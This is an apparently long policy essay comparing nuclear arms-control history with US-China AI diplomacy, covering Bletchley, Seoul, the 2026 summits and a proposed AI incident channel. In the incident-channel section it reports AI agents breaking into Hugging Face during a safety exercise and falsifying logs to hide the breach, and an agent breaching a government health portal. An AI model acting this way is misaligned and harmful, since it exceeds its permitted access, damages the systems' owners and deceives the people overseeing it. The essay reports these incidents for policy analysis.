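The Genesis order's single sentence on international collaboration has so far led to one large partnership, with Japan. The two governments each plan to spend $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and automated laboratories.

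Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, said that further partners would have to be "strong allies" that share American values, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*. That rules out China. After months of preparation, officials were still discussing how to share important data even with Japan. The partnership may teach American laboratories how to work with foreigners on a secure platform, but it strengthens one side of the rivalry.

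CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model people mention most often. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, some of which had recently been at war with each other. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. These rules made cooperation much easier, but they also meant that CERN had no weapons work to limit. CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the collaboration depended on political relations at least as much as it improved them.

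Fusion research is a closer comparison because it began in secret, alongside work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research on holding hot gas in magnetic fields. When Western physicists later doubted a Soviet result, a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed it in 1969. Rivals can evidently let outsiders check a claim inside a sensitive institute when both sides want the answer. But much of the research on laser fusion, which is closer to weapons physics, stayed secret until the 1990s.

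Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed a joint fusion project at their first summit in 1985, two years before they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Both agreements probably resulted from the same improvement in relations, rather than the first leading to the second. The project became ITER, a reactor under construction in France, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. The United States and China still compete over AI, and over fusion itself, despite decades of shared engineering.

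Joint science therefore seems a weak route to limits on AI, though it gives experts in each country contacts in the other. A joint project would probably help more if it studied the dangers of AI directly. For example, American and Chinese scientists could test whether DNA companies detect orders for AI-designed toxins, using harmless substitutes and publishing only the detection rates. Both countries would gain from better checks, and neither would have to show the other its best models.

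## What nuclear arms control shows about restraining rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, and their agreements are the longest record of two rivals limiting a technology that each thought could decide a war. Critics at the time often said that arms control was possible only when relations were already good enough to do without it. If they were right, nobody should expect a serious agreement on AI until the race is over. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, thinks they were only partly right.

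These cases are good evidence of what two rivals once managed to agree on and when, but much weaker evidence about causes because there are so few of them.

| Proposal or agreement | State of the rivalry | What it limited | What it left free | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | New and hardening | All dangerous nuclear work | American bombs, until the controls worked | Never agreed |
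| Hotline, June 1963 | Easing after a crisis | Nothing | Every weapon | Later modernised |
| Partial test ban, August 1963 | Easing after a crisis | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Tests underground | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Tense, with one shared fear | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The arsenals of five nuclear powers | Nearly universal, but four states outside it have the bomb |
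| Missile agreements, 1972 | Easing | Missile launchers and missile defences | Warheads per missile, bombers, research | The launcher freeze was for five years; the United States left the treaty on defences in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Easing after years of high tension | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
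| New START, 2010 | Fairly relaxed | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

Washington and Moscow signed agreements on five occasions, counting the hotline and the test ban as one, and four of these fell in periods when relations were improving. This does not strongly support the critics, because if relations were improving half the time and signings fell at random, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least four of the five falling in such periods.

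The result also depends on how one classifies the 1987 treaty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use it as their main example of an agreement that rivals negotiated in tense times. The talks began in a very tense period, but by the signing Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than two years and had met Ronald Reagan twice, so "easing" seems the better label. If Egel and Vaynman are right, only three of the five signings fell in good periods, as one would expect from chance.

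Perkovich argues that pursuing restraint can improve relations, which then makes more restraint possible. Better relations that seem to be a precondition for a treaty may therefore be partly a result of the talks that led to it.

The size of the arms cuts tracked the state of the rivalry more clearly than the signing of agreements did. The American and Soviet stockpiles peaked at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and Perkovich puts the United States and Russia at roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each in 2023. Most of that reduction came after the Cold War began to end. During the worst of the rivalry, the two countries agreed mainly on measures that did not change the size of their arsenals.

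### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards.

The order mattered because the plan might have collapsed halfway, after the Soviet Union had opened its mines and halted its bomb project. The United States would still have had its bombs and known how to make more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

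Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. With so many plausible causes and only one failure, nobody can say how much the unequal terms contributed. A cap on AI at today's level would offer China similarly unequal terms.

The failure of the Baruch Plan also suggests that a shared danger may not be enough to produce agreement. The American and Soviet governments both knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The two states still did not agree, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

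### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, some messages between the American and Soviet leaders took many hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. This hotline cost almost nothing and gave neither side an advantage. It is the closest nuclear precedent for a channel to share alerts about AI incidents.

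A complete ban on nuclear tests was much harder. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors should work and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests.

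Neither number of inspections could have given certainty, so the dispute was about how much doubt each government would accept. If instruments had recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year (an invented figure) and inspectors had chosen among them at random, they would have had a 6% chance of visiting the site of a secret test under the Soviet offer and a 14% chance under the American one. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but they could still have missed a test.

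Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification argues that technical ability alone does not determine which checks are good enough. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Both sides of the debate over a test ban relied on real science, but opponents assumed that cheats could do this easily and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a state would face if caught. A similar dispute could easily arise over how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect.

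The partial ban ended most of the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, but it did not slow the arms race much. Both countries conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 asked the most of countries that had no nuclear weapons. They promised never to acquire any and to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

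The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the treaty's text together while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. This makes the treaty the table's best example of cooperation during an intense rivalry. But each superpower was mainly restricting other countries, and neither gave up any warheads. Boudreaux and colleagues think even this agreement became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states.

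The rivalry soon delayed talks on a more demanding goal, limiting missiles. In August 1968, seven weeks after the signing of the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Washington dropped its plan to announce the talks. They did not start until November 1969.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany probably both helped keep that number down. The promises gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs.

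This treaty is also the closest nuclear precedent for AI for science, because it was meant to spread the benefits of a science while restricting its use in weapons. It did not always succeed. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

A similar bargain might appeal to Washington and Beijing, which could agree more easily to keep the most dangerous biological design tools away from terrorists and other governments than to limit their own research. Hatz notes two difficulties with such agreements. They divide the world into privileged members and everyone else, a long-standing criticism of the nuclear treaty. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the weights can spread in a way that has no close nuclear parallel.

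### The political bargain of 1972

President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a race in missile defences. In a secret letter of January 1967, which Perkovich quotes, he told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Congress and the public were pressing him to deploy such defences. He expected Moscow to respond in kind, leaving both countries with "colossal costs" and little extra security. A few years earlier, Schelling and Halperin had described rivals' shared interest in avoiding such an outcome.

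His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted the missile defences. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains how Nixon's government still came to sign a treaty against them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, planned a system called Safeguard with 12 sites, and believed that American electronics would eventually make it far better than anything the Soviets could build. The State Department and the government's arms control agency wanted to stop all such systems because they thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance.

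The Pentagon's position on a treaty shifted with Congress's willingness to fund missile defences. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get 12 sites, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to two, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. A year later, when Congress seemed more willing to pay, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Moscow insisted on equal numbers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

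The Pentagon also obtained terms that kept its options open. The treaty allowed research and some testing, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk. Opponents of missile defence and hawks could both support the treaty because they cared about different periods of time. The opponents saw it as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while its hawkish supporters expected it to hold the Soviets back until America was ready.

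A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. It left the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States accepted the smaller number partly because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile, neither of which the agreement limited.

Laird and Packard distrusted Moscow, but they came to support a limit because Congress had already restricted their own side. Something similar could happen with AI. If Congress restricted American laboratories despite opponents' argument that domestic rules would let China win the race, the officials who most want to stay ahead would have a new reason to seek an agreement that bound China as well.

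### New START and what has followed

New START, signed by Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

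The system for checking compliance broke down before the limits themselves did. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. According to Perkovich, Russia stopped taking part in information sharing in 2023. Each country then had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

Before the treaty expired, Moscow offered to keep the treaty's main limits in place for a time. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). By December Washington still had no negotiations under way with Russia or China, writes Daryl Kimball, who favours disarmament,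 in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no limits or timetable. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

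Trump called both Xi and Putin friends in Shenzhen, yet the three presidents agreed on less than Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev did in 1972, when the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. This is strong evidence that friendlier leaders are not enough to secure arms control.

China refuses three-way reductions with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Two statements suggest it may be willing to bargain, though neither amounts to a negotiating position. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, and said this would be hard for him. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also notes that Xi's statement before the meeting omitted China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first.

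Narrow agreements have lasted better. The United States and Russia still carry out several measures from the Cold War, including warnings before certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They also keep round-the-clock centres for urgent messages, one of which Washington used on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that its heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. China has joined few such arrangements, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before two long-range missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

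Even a simple communication channel can become part of the contest between rivals. Weisiger (2024) says in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that China has sometimes seemed willing to use its hotline with Washington to send signals. The more the Americans emphasise the hotline's importance, the more China can show its resolve by not answering. China also ended its nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Either government could likewise ignore or end an AI alert channel because of a dispute about something else.

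### Fear, parity and domestic politics as explanations

Fear is the most familiar explanation for these agreements. Weisiger thinks it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the threat of nuclear war vivid, and that nothing comparable has happened since the present rivalries worsened. The hotline supports his view because it followed within a year, but limits on missiles are weaker evidence because they took almost ten. Governments had also already been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, partly because voters were worried about fallout.

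Near-accidents had much less influence. In 1983 Soviet officials may have mistaken NATO's Able Archer exercise for preparations for an attack, and at other times faulty equipment gave false warnings. Weisiger doubts that these episodes made governments much more willing to negotiate. A frightening AI incident that harmed nobody might be forgotten just as quickly, although it could help officials who already wanted an alert channel.

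The lack of rough parity explains some of the failures better. An agreement in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb, and the 1964 proposal to freeze both sides' missiles would have left it behind. By the early 1970s it had caught up in land-based missiles, and it signed an arms control agreement. China's present refusal fits the same pattern. The pattern is also consistent with the argument from the formal models that parity removes the hope of a monopoly.

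But unequal agreements have succeeded too. Under the 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design. Egel and Vaynman therefore urge Washington to consider deals in which the two sides give up different things, including American missile defences. Weaker states seem to refuse a freeze that leaves them behind with nothing in return. For AI, this suggests that China would want something, such as chips or access to scientific models, in exchange for stopping while behind.

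Domestic politics determined what each government could offer. American presidents usually need their military's support for a treaty, and Perkovich says they have won it by funding weapons that the treaty does not cover. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that Nixon was using the missile talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". AI companies would probably have the most influence over a treaty on AI, and a president might have to win their support with contracts or cheap electricity.

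A proposal made for show at home can also lead to an agreement that nobody expected. In 1981 a Pentagon official, Richard Perle, persuaded Reagan to propose eliminating all intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich says one reason for the proposal was that an administration has to look interested in arms control if it wants Congress to fund new weapons. Gorbachev accepted six years later.

Maurer argues more broadly that people support the same treaty for different reasons. Some want disarmament because they blame war on arms industries and militarism. Others want stability, so they try to limit weapons that reward a first strike. Still others want an advantage over aggressive states, so they try to restrict those states more than their own. He thinks most successful agreements have combined these motives.

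This account fits 1972 very well, and Maurer's evidence about the American side is detailed. The Soviet side is much less clear because few relevant documents are available. The account is also hard to test, because almost any treaty has some supporters who want peace and others who want an advantage. Its practical lesson is that an American official who wants to beat China and one who fears superintelligence need not settle their differences before supporting the same limit.

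These explanations can all be partly true. A crisis may persuade leaders to talk, parity may give both sides an interest in stopping, and domestic politics may decide whether they can. Five signings are too few to separate the three, especially since several of the conditions were present together in 1972.

### How limits redirected competition

Limits on one kind of weapon often moved the competition to another. The clearest case is the launcher freeze of 1972. The American Minuteman III missile carried three warheads, so 550 missiles could strike up to 1,650 targets without additional silos. The Soviet Union built missiles that carried even more. Each country added thousands of strategic warheads over the following decade while the number of launchers changed relatively little.

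The redirection made the balance less stable in one respect. If each side has 100 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, ten missiles could in principle destroy all 100. This increases the incentive to strike first, which arms control was supposed to reduce.

According to Maurer, some negotiators support arms control to gain an advantage over their rivals. They use treaties to delay a contest until conditions suit them, or to shift it from quantity to quality if their own engineers are better. The Pentagon, for example, insisted on continuing research into missile defence. A treaty with such supporters can hold for decades, but they will want to leave it when the technology is ready.

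A limit on AI training would redirect competition too. Developers could train smaller models more efficiently, or give a finished model more computing power to work through each question. Daley warns that the second method can add new abilities without a new training run. Negotiators would need to revise the limit often, whereas the launcher freeze stayed the same for five years.

Governments might also put more money and chips into AI for science if they could not compete in the largest general models. Better batteries and medicines would be welcome, but a contest in biological design, where small models can be dangerous, could be worse than having no limit on the largest models. The example of 1972 suggests that negotiators should consider where states will compete next before choosing what to restrict.

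A treaty that moves competition somewhere safer is still useful, even if the total effort stays the same. Underground tests put much less fallout into the air than open-air tests, and a fixed, known number of launchers was easier to plan for.

### What a few treaties cannot prove

Perkovich notes that of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals or cuts to them. That is one pair out of a possible 36, though many of the others, such as Britain and France, are allies. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's civilian nuclear plants, and they exchange lists of these plants every year, but they have not limited their weapons. China, America's main rival in AI, has never negotiated limits on its nuclear arsenal.

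The famous treaties therefore show that one pair of rivals could agree, not that rivals usually do. They are also not independent cases, because the talks of the 1980s used methods, habits and sometimes diplomats from the 1970s. Success in one decade made success in the next more likely. A new pair of rivals would have no earlier talks to build on.

It is also impossible to know what would have happened without the treaties. The two countries might have stopped building missiles in the 1970s anyway because of the expense, or they might equally have built many more. Deterrence, caution and luck may explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as well as any agreement does.

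The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union still negotiated agreements in 1987 and 1991. Egel and Vaynman take this as evidence that a violation need not end cooperation. But a radar station takes years to build, which gave Washington plenty of time to complain. Tolerating a violation could be far more dangerous with AI, because a secret project might leave much less time to respond.

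### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. This is reasonable, but it makes nuclear history more useful for raising questions about AI than for making predictions.

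Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general technology, so capping it might deprive patients of medicines and companies of products. Scrapping missiles did neither, so a government that capped AI would face more opposition at home. The difference is smaller for a ban on particular biological work, which would affect only a few laboratories.

Governments also built the first nuclear weapons themselves and could promise to stop. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president who signed a limit would have to enforce it on firms with their own investors, lawyers and foreign customers. Beijing could probably impose a limit on its companies more easily than Washington could, but American officials might suspect that it would choose not to. However, only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and all of them need advanced chips. Hatz reports that several researchers want to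 control the supply of chips roughly as governments control uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation.

People disagree much more about the danger of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. This is an obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than Hatz's sources suggest, since the Baruch Plan failed even though people agreed about the danger. Governments need to agree on how restraint would benefit them, as well as on how much harm a disaster would do. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly say that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

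The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how long a lead lasts. America's nuclear monopoly ended after four years, partly because of Soviet spying. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other regardless of what either did next, so another hundred missiles would have changed little. Daley warns that AI may offer no such basis for restraint if winning the race could bring a lasting monopoly. However, Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that even very strict secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind.

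Nobody knows which of these descriptions fits AI. If rivals keep catching up within months, the two governments may eventually conclude, as Johnson did in 1967, that each is spending a great deal without gaining an advantage. If a large enough lead can last, the state that has it will be in the position the United States was in in 1946, but with less reason to expect its monopoly to end.

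## What states have agreed on AI since 2023

Governments have negotiated about AI without knowing how long a lead in it would last. The texts they have signed since 2023 are good evidence of how much they were willing to agree to at each date, but much weaker evidence of why they did not agree to more. The table groups the main results by the four levels of agreement.

| Date | Result | Who took part | Level |
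|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Talks |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | Testing and limits, but promised by companies |
| November 2024 | Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Shared testing practice |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | United States and China | Limit on a use, unchecked |
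| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Talks |
| April 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Scientists from 11 countries | Research priorities that bind no state |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Talks |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Talks |
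| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks and incident alerts |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | United States and China, by the American account | Limit on a use, unwritten and unchecked |

### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Both countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that cybersecurity and biotechnology were particular concerns. The signatories promised more meetings and a shared scientific assessment of the risks.

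On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. The United States and several allies joined, but China did not, although the two powers had agreed to talk a day earlier.

The written commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. If states had made this promise and somebody could check it, it would be a limit on development, the most demanding kind of agreement. But each company chooses its own threshold, and, as Brundage observes, leading companies' policies let them relax safeguards when competitors do. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on common thresholds for severe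 risks.

By November 2024, several governments had set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco that month. Members ran the same tests on one of Meta's models to find out why different laboratories got different results. They did cooperate on testing, but anyone could download the model, so nobody had to reveal a secret. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

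### The promise about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, on the day President Biden raised tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports an account of the talks by Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. He says the American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese side concentrated on export controls, which he takes as a sign of bad faith. A Chinese official could fairly reply that chip controls hurt China more than any other part of American AI policy.

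Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two governments agreed on this even though China had by then stopped talking to Washington about its nuclear arsenal.

The promise was probably easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping a person involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise. The United States restricted chip sales again about two weeks after the promise was made.

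### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government, by contrast, complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Their reasons were different enough that not every missing signature can be counted as an effect of rivalry.

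A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a non-binding declaration that listed voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The number of signatures had roughly tripled since Bletchley as the texts moved from catastrophic risk to the benefits of AI, so it is a poor measure of progress on safety.

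In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a panel of 40 scientists and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can report on the evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and neither it nor the dialogue covers military AI. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against and 117 countries voted in favour.

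China supports the UN's role and in July 2025 also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. The United States seems to object to permanent international bodies more than to declarations, since it signed the New Delhi declaration in the same month that it voted against the panel. Also that February, about a third of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain supported a declaration on military AI, but China and the United States did not.

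### Scientists in Singapore and China's safety institutions

More than a hundred researchers met in Singapore in April 2025, when American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145%. They came from American and Chinese universities, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and several safety institutes. The resulting Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in three areas: measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It also identifies work that competitors could share without losing much, such as some evaluation methods.

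This is good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree during a trade war on what to study. It is weaker evidence that their governments can agree, because a scientist who signs a list of research questions makes no concessions on a government's behalf.

A government that wants to exchange testing methods also needs a counterpart, and China has no single agency like the British or American institute. In early 2025, a group of Chinese universities, state research bodies and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in such meetings. Its members include some of the experts who RAND reported were concerned about shared risks. The coalition can send knowledgeable people to a meeting, but it is less clear whether it could protect an American secret or promise that a Chinese company would hand over test results.

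In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the Treasury, which does not test models, led the talks with China rather than the center.

### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

In early April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release because of the risk to computer security. Mythos had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including nearly 300 in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Tech Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese models might match Mythos within six to twelve months.

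Trump visited Beijing the following month. On the flight home on 15 May he said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When a reporter asked which ones, he said they were the ones "that we talk about all the time". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that Washington could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead".

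By mid-September, prospects for the next summit looked poor. Trump had rejected the AI executives' request for a slowdown, and his adviser David Sacks said China had "already rejected" one too. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying, "We don't have trust and we can't verify." It also mentions American accusations that China was extracting capabilities from American models, and Chinese accusations that Washington wanted a monopoly.

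Yet Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York a few days later and proposed that each country notify the other of serious incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, though their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

On 24 September, shortly before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. Xi then said publicly that AI must remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). In the private talks, he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each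 other", according to a paraphrase of the Chinese account in the Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*.

The two governments' written accounts of the result agree closely. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" together as one of eight items. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence".

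The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term for AI. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text still uses "AI". That text also records a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter as much for safety as the AI channel if an AI system ever causes a military alarm.

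On the Saturday after the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### What the incident channel would carry

An alert channel needs a rule for when to use it, and neither the United States nor China has published one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would report. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

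Specialists interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would expect one when an AI agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

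In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. That would count under Triolo's rule, but probably not under Chan's. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's rule would not cover that breach, because Australia is neither the United States nor China. A warning sent through a channel between Washington and Beijing helps other countries only if one of the two governments passes it on.

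Triolo also points out that each government must first learn of an incident, which means making its companies report. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly since November 2025. California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, but the usual deadline is 15 days, which would be far too slow for an agent moving through a foreign network. The Trump administration is also trying to override state AI laws.

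Reporting rules don't help until the company itself knows about an incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. Even if a hotline had already been running, the US government would have had nothing to tell China for a week.

A government that knows of an escape may still keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting the escape would do it 10 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while silence would do it 40 if the victim later traced the attack. A government that considers only its own interests should send the alert if it thinks the chance of being traced is above 25%. Falsified logs lower that chance. Better methods of tracing attacks would raise it and so make the channel more useful, even though no one would negotiate about those methods as part of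 the channel.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness depends on who staffs it and how much each government cares about it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which would require a way to bypass the technical staff. Triolo expects the channel to remain useful in tense periods if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

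### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November, Bessent supported an exchange of testing methods, which would have been the first American-Chinese result at the level of shared testing. The Straits Times reported it only as something he expected, and neither his remarks after the Shenzhen meeting nor the Chinese account mentions it.

Bessent instead brought back the understanding about military decisions. His wording shifted within a single interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order to begin a war.

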